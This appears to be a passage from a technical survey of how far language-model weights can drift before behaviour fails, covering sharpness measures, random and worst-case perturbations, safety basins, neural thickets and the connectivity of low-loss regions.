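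Adaptive sharpness measures sensitivity to changes scaled to the size of each weight. In the two-weight model, the largest eigenvalue for these relative changes is 4 at every minimum, which removes the difference between the two versions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, call it the most prominent response to the rescaling problem, but it did not restore the link between sharpness and generalisation in their tests, which were mostly on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Sharpness correlated more closely with training choices such as the learning rate than with generalisation, and in several cases the sharper models made fewer errors on data unlike their training data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*,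 also found small networks whose flattest solutions generalise badly.

Adjusting each weight for its size is also not enough for transformers. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling. For example, two of the matrices in a transformer's attention mechanism affect the output only through their product, so rotating both in matching ways changes nearly every weight but not the function the transformer computes.

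Some researchers therefore look for measures that no rewriting of the network can change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to define distance, so a move is long if it changes the outputs a lot. But *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out that most machine-learning models have parameter values where the Fisher matrix is singular, so some directions there have zero length under this definition. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) deals with this by treating all equivalent versions of a network as a single point and measuring curvature only in directions that lead to a different point.

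These measures are suited to comparing functions, but they are a poor guide to drift of a fixed size. They assign the same value to (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the amount w₂ can drift without harm differs by a factor of ten between the two.

### Random perturbations

The most direct test is to add noise to the weights and run the model again. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning, takes the average rise in loss over K random perturbations:

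ΔL = (1/K) Σ [L(θ* + δₖ) − L(θ*)]

It uses this instead of the Hessian's trace, which is unstable to estimate and takes too much computation for large language models. Each perturbation requires one evaluation of the model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compared another perturbation-based estimate with the true largest eigenvalue on Pythia-14m, a language model small enough for exact calculation, and the two stayed close throughout training.

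Perturbations also work with pass-or-fail scores, for which the Hessian is useless. If a fraction p of all directions is safe at a given distance, the chance that m random directions all pass is pᵐ. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, 44 passes without a failure support, with 99% confidence, the claim that over 90% of directions are safe. At the same confidence, a claim of over 99% takes 459 passes, and over 99.9% takes 4,603. The required number of passes does not depend on how many weights the model has.

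Chen and colleagues used a version of this test that allows for some failures, with 100,000 samples. For the seven-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they claim with 99% confidence that noise of scale 0.01 leaves the safety score unchanged in over 90% of directions. The 0.01 figure is doubtful because safety stays constant only up to 0.001 in their own raw scores.

At any scale, a random sample gives no information about the rarest directions. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any particular axis, or about 1/84,000 for a model with seven billion weights. If the loss rises steeply along one axis and is flat along the others, a random perturbation barely moves the weights along the steep axis, so 44 random tests, or even 44 million, would almost certainly all pass.

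This gap matters in practice because learning does not choose directions at random. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction by repeatedly adjusting a perturbation to do more damage, and found that even a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning on a dataset unlike the original did less damage than this, but more than random noise of the same size. In Altaf's test, described earlier, however, a random update did far more harm than the real one. The damage from random perturbations is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from learning. One remedy is to sample from the system's own recorded updates, though this covers only the kinds of update it has already made.

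### Volume

A volume estimate combines how far the weights can move in every direction, without changing the model's behaviour much, into one number. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how likely random initial weights are to behave like a given trained model. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a chance of one in 10^360,000,000 that the outputs would be within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained model's.

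A set of weights counts towards the volume only if every point on the straight line between it and the trained weights also behaves similarly. This restriction makes the volume measurable. The software picks a random direction from the trained weights, finds the distance r at which the model's behaviour has changed too much, and repeats this for other directions. In the simplest version, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.

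However, a few very long directions can account for nearly all of this average. Take a region shaped like an ellipsoid, with radius 1 along half of its 1,000 axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction almost always has a large component along the short axes, so the typical measured distance is only 1.4, and the volume estimate is too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰.

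Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for the extra weight this gives them. They identify those directions from the averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. This raised their estimates considerably, and because the method very rarely overestimates, they treat higher estimates as better. They say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

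The estimates fell in the expected order. An image classifier deliberately trained to do badly on unseen images had a smaller volume than a normal one, and volumes tended to shrink as models learned more. The size of the numbers is less informative, because in 31 million dimensions a 1% change in the exponent for Pythia 31M corresponds to a change of about 30% in average width. The probability also depends on where the region is, since initial weights are usually small and are unlikely to land in a region far from zero, however wide it is.

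A region of good behaviour can also have a large volume even when small parameter changes in some directions leave it. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a rectified network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around every non-trivial minimum has infinite volume. The thin, endless strip in the two-weight model is a simple case. Scherlis and Belrose exclude most of the strip by counting only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region. Even by this measure, a region with a large volume can have an edge close to the trained weights.

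### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different parameter values fit the data equally well. It describes the low-loss region by how fast it shrinks as the limit on the loss becomes stricter. If V(c) is the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most c above the minimum, then for small c, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

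V(c) ∝ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight and the loss x², the region where the loss is below c has a width proportional to c^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With the loss x⁴, the width is proportional to c^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The Hessian of x⁴ is zero at the minimum and gives no further detail, but λ still describes how flat the minimum is.

In simple cases, the coefficient λ is half the number of independent directions that change the loss, according to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). When the paper's small network moved to a solution that fixed three more parameters, λ rose by 3/2. For the two-weight model, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because the loss changes across the strip but not along it. The strip's width differs between the two points, but this affects only the constant in front of c^λ. The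 coefficient therefore reflects how many directions the parameters can move in freely, but not how far they can move in the others.

For a large network, researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander around the trained values, with gradient steps that pull them towards low loss and random noise that pushes them about. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives the estimate as

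λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where n is here the number of training examples and β sets how strongly low loss attracts the weights. This takes far more computation than a few random perturbations, and, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, someone must choose how large a neighbourhood to consider. The theory also defines λ only at a minimum, which networks in training have usually not reached. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) nevertheless applies the estimate throughout training, citing earlier tests in which it gave reliable results there.

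### Sensitivity to control settings

Control settings need other methods. A retrieval size is a whole number, so it has no derivative, and a learning rate may range over several powers of ten. Variance-based analysis, introduced by the mathematician Ilya Sobol, varies all the settings at once over chosen ranges and divides the variation in the result among them. The first-order index of setting Xᵢ is

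Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order Sobol index of a parameter Xᵢ measures how much the result Y, averaged over all the other parameters, changes with Xᵢ. The total index also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ.

Suppose that two settings vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1 around a default of 0, and that they change a score by

Y = x₁ + x₁x₂

An engineer who varies one setting at a time from the default will conclude that x₂ has no effect, because Y stays at 0 whenever x₁ is 0. But when x₁ = 1, moving x₂ from −1 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 2. The first-order indices, 3/4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, don't show this effect either. The total indices, 1 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂, do show it because they include the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

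Settings that appear unimportant individually can matter as a group. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022), which uses a related index, gives an example in which two variables each appear about a hundred times less important than a third, but together matter about as much as the third.

With d settings there are 2ᵈ − 1 indices, one for each setting or combination of settings, so analysts usually compute only the first-order and total ones, as *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018) explains. Even these require many runs. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) analyses a biological model with 17 parameters, using two tables of 25,000 random sets of parameter values and another table of the same length for each parameter, for a total of 475,000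 runs. If each run meant training a network for an hour, one machine would need 54 years.

Total indices also count each interaction more than once, so they can add up to more than 1. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) uses Shapley effects, a method from game theory that divides the credit for joint results. In the example above, the two settings would split their interaction equally, giving shares of 7/8 and 1/8.

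However, a setting can account for much of the variance in the score without causing failure. If the threshold b is 0.9, a setting that moves the score between 0.91 and 0.99 may have a high index but never takes the system out of the good region. Computing the indices for whether the system passes the threshold, instead of for the score itself, solves this problem. Both kinds of index can still understate the danger of a setting that is harmless over 99% of its range and disastrous in the rest, because a rare failure adds little variance. Both also depend on the ranges that the analyst chose.

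### Tests of which measures predict robustness

Flatness has predicted robustness to weight changes better than it has predicted generalisation. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), language models trained towards flatter minima forgot less during later fine-tuning and were more robust to random noise in their weights and to quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type language models by several methods, and those that lost the least performance under random noise also lost the least when fine-tuned. However, methods that flatten the minimum may also change other properties of a model, so these comparisons do not prove that flatness itself was the cause.

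Researchers also don't agree on which version of sharpness to test. The benchmark *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes five versions, which differ in how they choose perturbations and adjust for the size of the weights.

The margin-to-spread ratio has also shown some promise as a measure of sensitivity. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, take the model's score for the right answer, subtract the average score of the wrong answers, and divide by the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. If the right answer scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. It needs only the outputs of the unperturbed model, so it takes much less compute than a Hessian.

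In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a model's loss before fine-tuning poorly predicted how well it would learn new tasks for a given amount of forgetting. Models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, always started with a lower loss than those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. With enough training data, though, the AdamW models learned new tasks better for the same amount of forgetting. On one mathematics dataset, they overtook the Muon models at 320 words or word pieces of training text per weight for models with 30 million weights, and at only 10 for models with 600 million. Similarly, the margin-to-spread ratio was higher for the Muon models when training data were scarce, but higher for the AdamW models when data were plentiful.

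The margin-to-spread ratio is an incomplete measure of robustness to drift, because rescaling a network's weights can make it fragile without changing any output. The ratio probably works in these tests because the models compared have similar designs and training, so their weights are unlikely to differ in scale as much as the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A system that rewrites its own weights could lose that similarity over time, so a check based on outputs alone would also need occasional tests with perturbed weights.

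## How far a language model's weights can move before behaviour fails

How far a language model's weights can move before behaviour fails depends on the direction of the move and on which ability has to be preserved. In a model with seven billion weights, adding random noise of about 0.001 to each weight leaves test scores almost unchanged, but noise six times as large can destroy the model's ability to write code. A much shorter move in a badly chosen direction can do as much damage.

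### Basins under random noise

Peng and colleagues coined "safety basin" for the area around a chat model's weights in which its refusals hold steady under random noise. Chen and colleagues extended their test to other abilities, using chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model. They scored basic language ability with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval and safety with AdvBench, which contains harmful requests that a model should refuse. For each model, they drew a random direction δ, with an independent standard normal value for every weight. They then added αδ to the model's weights θ and measured the scores as α grew. The noise scale α is the typical change in each weight. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves.

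Most of the curves were flat at first and then dropped steeply. Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores of 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 on MMLU up to a noise scale of 0.0015. Its coding score fell earlier and less abruptly:

| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

With a threshold of b = 0.85, the model tolerates noise of 0.002. With b = 0.7, it tolerates twice as much.

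These scores cast further doubt on the claim that noise of 0.01 leaves safety unchanged in over 90% of directions, because at 0.006 the same model can no longer solve a single coding problem. A misplaced decimal point may explain the discrepancy. For another result, Chen and colleagues give the noise scale as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in an appendix. If all the appendix values are ten times too large, the claim is consistent with the coding scores.

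Basin width differed between models and abilities. In Llama and Qwen, safety survived about as much noise as basic language ability did, and coding survived less. In the Mistral model, safety was much more fragile. Easier tests tended to have wider basins. Similarly, in three models that also process images, reading text in a picture survived more noise than harder visual reasoning did.

Among six Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones had wider basins. The smallest, with half a billion weights, barely had a flat area, while the basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the seven-billion-weight one. The total distance the weights can move grows faster than the width, because noise of scale σ on d weights has a length of about σ√d. Doubling σ and going from 7 to 32 billion weights makes the tolerated distance about four times as long. Chen and colleagues have no firm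 explanation for the basins, but they suggest that a model with many more weights than it needs has many equivalent settings, which may lie close together.

They also propose that pretraining creates a wide basin for basic ability, and that fine-tuning then creates narrower basins inside it for coding, mathematics and safety. The widths fit this account. However, all the models they compared had already been fine-tuned, because untuned models could not hold the conversations the tests required, so the comparison does not show what the basin looked like before fine-tuning.

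### Pass-or-fail scores and likelihoods

Peng and colleagues measured a gradual decline in capability, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how the tests were scored. Peng's tests used the likelihood that a model gives to each answer, while Chen's counted successful answers.

An example shows how the two scores can diverge. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by 2 in the logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose also that each 0.001 of noise reduces this lead by 0.5.

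| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right answer | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Model's choice | right | right | right | right | tie |

As noise is added to the weights, the probability of the correct answer falls from the start, but the model still chooses that answer until it loses its lead over the alternatives. On a test with many questions, the pass rate stays flat while the correct answer keeps its lead on nearly all of them, and collapses if many of those leads vanish at about the same noise level. If the leads vary widely in size, the pass rate declines gradually, which may be why the coding score did.

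The basins may therefore be an artefact of counting passes. Chen and colleagues argue that they reflect "semantic stability", and support this with a small experiment. They gave one harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B and to nine copies with random noise in their weights. Each copy always chose the most likely next word, so any difference between the answers had to come from the weights. All the copies refused, but in different words.

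The experiment shows that a basin extends beyond the area in which no word of the output changes. But the same threshold effect could apply to the decision to refuse, if the model favours refusal so strongly that many different sentences lead to it. One prompt is also very little evidence, and refusal is an easy case because a model can refuse in many different words, whereas one wrong digit makes a mathematics answer wrong. Repeating the test on many mathematics problems and measuring how the probability of a correct final answer changes would give stronger evidence.

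The flat area is real for someone who only needs correct answers, but it can hide an approaching failure. In the example, the model at a noise scale of 0.003 still answers correctly, although it has lost three-quarters of its lead. A self-tuning system that tracks only its pass rate would get little warning before a collapse, so it should also track likelihoods.

### Random, worst and learned directions

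At the smallest distance that Chen and colleagues plotted along the worst direction, every ability had already collapsed. Random tests miss this because they spread their movement over so many dimensions. Noise with σ = 0.01 on seven billion weights has a length of about

0.01 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 837

but along any single direction chosen in advance, it typically moves the weights by only 0.01. A model can therefore pass every random test at a distance of 837 and still fail after moving a distance of 1 in one particular direction.

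The Hessian H gives the size of the gap for small moves from a minimum. Random noise raises the loss by ½σ²tr(H) on average. A move of the same length, σ√d, straight along the most sharply curved direction raises it by ½σ²dλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The ratio of worst-case to average damage is therefore

dλ / tr(H)

This is 1 if the loss curves equally in all directions, and d if it curves in only one.

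Losses that Chen and colleagues published for a small GPT-2-type model with 127 million weights allow a rough estimate. Noise of 0.005 raised its loss from 3.05 to 3.07, and noise of 0.01 raised it to 3.13. Doubling the noise multiplied the damage by four, as the formula predicts, and the trace comes out at about 1,600. They also fine-tuned the model on C4, a collection of web pages. Taking their units at face value, the loss on the original data rose by 0.46 when the weights had moved about 0.56, and by 1.85 at twice that distance. This is again a factor of four, and it implies a curvature of about 2.9 in the direction of learning. The largest eigenvalue cannot be smaller than that, so the ratio is at least about

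127,000,000 × 2.9 / 1,600 ≈ 230,000

The formula underestimates the damage from larger moves. It predicts that noise of 0.03 would raise this model's loss by 0.72, but the measured rise was 3.03. It therefore explains the gap between random and worst-case damage near the minimum, but not the steep rise in loss further out.

In the same data, fine-tuning on C4 did far more damage than random noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far. This counts against another argument by Chen and colleagues, who expect noise to set an upper limit on the harm from ordinary fine-tuning because fine-tuning aims to improve a model and noise does not. The weaker claim that models which resist noise also resist forgetting has exceptions too. One version of the model, trained with mild random rescaling of its internal signals, withstood noise better than the ordinary version but lost more during fine-tuning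 on C4.

The harm from moving a model's weights in a learned direction depends on the new training data. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights towards its official long-text variant affected safety much as random noise did. But after a few steps of training on harmful examples, the model rapidly lost all its abilities and stopped giving factual answers.

Distance alone is thus a poor guide to whether a model still works. The worst-case search shows that models within the basin's radius can be useless, and useful models can also lie outside it. For a noise scale of 0.003, the radius is about 251. Chen and colleagues state that all the common fine-tuned models they measured lie within it, and the long-text variant does, at a distance of 152. But by their own figures, a mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained further was 359 from its starting point.

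Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. If such a weight has a value of 1, removing it moves the parameters by a distance of 1. Adding noise of 0.001 to each of seven billion weights moves them by 84, but changes the critical weight by only about a thousandth of its value. Testing with random noise is therefore very unlikely to reveal it.

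### A guarantee from random noise

A basin in random directions does give some protection in the worst direction. Let S be a score between 0 and 1, and let S̄(θ) be its average when normal noise of scale σ is added to the weights θ. For any other weights θ′, Chen and colleagues show that

S̄(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result comes from randomized smoothing, a method that researchers developed to protect classifiers from altered inputs. It needs no assumption about the network's design. Adding noise turns each set of weights into a cloud of possible models. If the centres of two clouds are much less than σ apart, the clouds overlap almost completely, so their average scores must be similar, whatever direction separates them.

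With σ = 0.003 and an average score of 0.9 under noise, the guaranteed score falls quickly with distance:

| Distance moved | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed average score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the guaranteed radius, but guaranteeing even a score of 0.5 at that distance would require the score under noise to start above 0.999. The shortest fine-tuning move they list is 0.071, on a harmful dataset, and an ordinary run on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the weights by 0.25. Both moves are far larger than the guaranteed radius, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

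The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy copies, not to the fine-tuned model itself. A model at exactly θ′ could fail while nearly all its neighbours succeed. In practice, a system could add noise to its weights once and use the result, and Chen and colleagues observe that a single noisy copy performs about as well as the average. However, their formal bound for a single copy requires a limit on how quickly the original score can change as the weights move, and a score that jumps between pass and fail has no such limit.

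Doubling σ doubles the guaranteed distance if the score under noise stays the same. But more noise usually lowers that score, so extending the guarantee requires a wider basin, not just more noise.

### Overlapping regions

A useful model has to do several things well at once, so its good region is the overlap of the good regions for each ability:

G = G_language ∩ G_mathematics ∩ G_coding ∩ G_safety

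The weights can move in a given direction only until the first ability fails. Suppose each of these four abilities survives a given amount of noise in 90% of random directions. The model keeps all four in 90% of directions if the same directions harm all of them, in about 66% if the failures are independent, and in 60% if no direction harms more than one. Measuring each ability's survival rate separately cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer needs to score every perturbed copy on all four abilities.

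The ability that fails first also depends on the direction. Under random noise, coding failed first in Qwen2.5-7B, but in other directions safety can fail first. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a chat model to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which this training data pushes the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and did the same for matching examples of secure code. MMLU scores held up to about the same distance in both directions, but safety failed at a much shorter distance in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code one. A system that checked only its general ability could therefore miss a loss of safety.

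### Neural thickets

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) looked for random weight changes that improve a model, whereas the tests described so far measured how much harm a change does. They made 1,000 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, added random noise with a scale of 0.005 to each copy, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks. Almost every change made the smallest model worse. In a related test with 500 copies per model, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

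Most of the improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and found that copies that did well on one task often did badly on others. Rankings on different tasks agreed less in larger models. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts. They saw a similar effect in a small network trained to continue curves. Random changes gave useful variety after training on many kinds of curve, but very little after training only on straight lines.

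A share of 64% is weaker evidence for experts than it seems. If g is the gradient of the loss on one task, random noise changes that loss by roughly

σ‖g‖Z + ½σ²tr(H)

where Z is a standard normal random number. The first term is as likely to help as to harm, and the second does harm on average if the loss curves upwards. If the second term is small, about half of all random changes help a little, and copies that merely tie with the original raise the share further. So the rise from 0% to 64% could mainly mean that noise becomes harmless in larger models. Larger gains are better evidence, and Gan and Isola found that copies at least 5% better than the original also became more common with size. The growing difference between the rankings has a similar alternative explanation. Noise that breaks a small model lowers all its scores together, which makes the rankings alike, and larger models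 break less often.

Gan and Isola also turned the idea into a training method, RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best on 200 examples, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of computing power for training. Part of the gain was superficial. On GSM8K, with a three-billion-weight model, RandOpt made 19.0% of the answers correct only by fixing their format, and 12.3% by correcting the reasoning.

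Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they do not depend on changing the weights. Perturbing one component in the first of the model's many layers recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown. They then left the weights alone and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some words over others, by adding the same random numbers to its logits at every step. They selected copies and took votes as before. A simpler comparison dropped the selection too, and took a vote among ordinary random samples from the unchanged model. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model:

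| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Average of perturbed weights | 68.4% | 62.0% |
| Noise in all weights, selection and voting | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Noise in the logits, selection and voting | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary sampling and voting | 92.1% | 77.7% |

In this comparison, the method that adds noise to the weights had 5,000 candidates, and the method that adds noise to the logits had 1,000. When both had 5,000, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method won three of the other six. On weaker models, voting without selection sometimes did worse because too many of the samples were wrong. Averaging the weights of the perturbed copies gave almost no benefit, which suggests that the copies did not share a direction that improved the model.

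Dufour and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of noise act alike. A small weight change alters the logits approximately linearly, and at a noise scale of 0.001 this linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next word. This fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The explanation therefore works well for the smallest noise scales in RandOpt, which range from 0.001 to 0.003, but poorly for the scale of 0.005 that Gan and Isola used to map the surroundings of their models. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist there, and they tested no language model above about seven billion weights.

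*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a different reason why small changes can produce apparent experts. It studies LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Most of what LoRA added to a model's internal signals was the same for every input, and keeping only this constant part preserved 85% of the gain on 17 tasks, averaged over 18 models. Training only one constant vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. On this view, the original model already has the ability, and a constant shift in its internal signals is enough to bring it out. A random weight change that happens to shift those signals in a useful direction would do the same.

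The constant push alone can produce most of the gain, but it isn't always necessary. When Gröger and colleagues removed it, LoRA kept 61% of its gain on the tasks, and it kept more when they used other removal methods. The constant push alone did less well when the model had to learn something arbitrary, such as a letter cipher, where it preserved 74% of the gain. Learning new facts may therefore require different kinds of weight change from switching between existing abilities.

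The experiments agree that many random changes leave a large model about as good as before, or better, at a given task, which matters more for drift than the dispute over experts. But random drift could change what the model is good at, because a copy with the same average score may be better at mathematics and worse at chemistry. The constant vectors contain only about 40,000 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion weights, so learning may need relatively few directions. Behaviour can therefore be very sensitive to a small set of directions and insensitive to most others, as the estimate of dλ/tr(H) also indicates.

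### Model size and length of training

Larger models tolerate more noise, but longer training may make a model less tolerant. Springer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining a model for too long makes its weights less robust to random noise, and that this makes later fine-tuning more harmful. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the basin of their small GPT-2-type model widened steadily during pretraining. They suggest that the randomness of gradient descent gradually moves a model towards flatter areas, even after its loss has stopped improving much.

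The finding about training length contradicts Springer and colleagues, but the finding about size does not, since a model can be large without having trained for unusually long. Perhaps the basin first widens during training and later narrows. The small model trained on about eight times as much text as the standard rule for using computing power efficiently recommends, and its basin might have narrowed with more training. The two results also come from different models, so other differences in training could explain the disagreement.

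Whether longer training makes a model more or less robust could also depend on how robustness is measured. Suppose that noise raises the loss of a briefly trained model from 3.0 to 3.2, and that of a longer-trained one from 2.8 to 3.1. The longer-trained model is more sensitive, because its loss rises by 0.3 instead of 0.2, but its loss is still lower after the noise. If good behaviour requires a loss below 3.15, only the longer-trained model remains in the good region. Longer training can therefore make a model more sensitive and still let its weights move further before behaviour fails, as long as its lower starting loss makes up for the steeper rise.

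The answer matters most for systems that keep learning by updating their weights. Such a system usually stays the same size as its training gets longer, so it gets no further benefit from size but is fully exposed to any harm from overtraining.

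## Whether good regions are connected

A system with a wide good region can tolerate errors in its parameters, but if its best parameters keep changing, it also needs a path to the new ones. Whether a path exists depends partly on how many spare parameters the system has.

### Two branches and a spare pair

In the two-weight model with weights a and b, the solutions of ab = 1 form two separate branches, so no path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) keeps the output at 1.

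Now suppose the model has a second pair of weights, so that its output for the input 1 is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The following path leads from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0), in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, and keeps the output at exactly 1:

| Change | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ | a₁b₁ | a₂b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower b₁ and raise b₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
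| Lower a₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower a₁ to −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower b₁ and b₂ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower a₂ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Where two weights move together, one product falls exactly as fast as the other rises. A smoother path is (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), with t running from 0° to 180°. It passes through (0, 0, 1, 1) at 90°, and the output is cos²t + sin²t = 1 at every point along it.

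The solutions of a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 form a single connected set. If u = a + b and v = a − b for each pair, then ab = (u² − v²)/4. With one pair, the equation ab = 1 becomes u² = 4 + v², so u is either at least 2 or at most −2 and cannot change sign along a continuous path of solutions. With two pairs, the equation becomes u₁² + u₂² = 4 + v₁² + v₂². For any given v₁ and v₂, the solutions form a circle, so u₁ and u₂ can each change sign as a point moves round it.

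The second pair makes the route possible only if it is free to produce the required output while the first pair changes. If the model had to satisfy a₁b₁ = 1 to answer the old question and a₂b₂ = 1 to answer a different one, the solutions would form four separate pieces. A system that uses its spare capacity to learn something new could therefore lose connections between its solutions.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in a small network with two hidden units that computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Exchanging the two units gives an equally good network, but every path between the two versions passes through networks that get at least one case wrong. If a third unit temporarily stands in for one of them, the two can be exchanged without errors.

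### Loss barriers

Researchers usually test for connections by measuring a loss barrier. For two trained models θ_A and θ_B, the barrier on the straight line between them is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of [L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

A barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two sets of weights has a higher loss than the same mixture of their losses. The straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) passes through the point where all four weights are zero and the squared error is 1. The barrier is therefore 1, even though a curved path with zero loss everywhere joins the same two points. So a high barrier on a straight line is not evidence that a region is disconnected.

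### Theorems for wide networks

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves that some very wide networks have connected good regions at every threshold, if "good" means a training loss no higher than some value. The main theorem has these conditions:

- every unit in a layer receives signals from all units in the previous layer;
- the first hidden layer has at least 2N units, where N is the number of training examples, and later layers get steadily narrower;
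- the activation function is strictly increasing and made of straight pieces, like the leaky rectified linear unit, which shrinks negative signals instead of replacing them with zero;
- the training examples are all different, and the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as the usual losses are.

The proof starts with any two sets of weights and changes the first layer of one to match that of the other without changing any output, which is possible because there are 2N units. The N examples then produce linearly independent signals in that layer, so the network can produce any desired list of outputs with suitable weights. From each starting point, the proof moves the outputs in a straight line towards the same list, which has a lower loss. Because the loss is convex, it never rises along either path, and the two paths meet.

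Nguyen proves a weaker result for networks with only N units in one hidden layer. From every starting point, there is a path to the lowest possible loss along which the loss never increases, but there may be several separate valleys. For ordinary rectified linear units, every hidden layer needs at least 2N units to guarantee a connected region.

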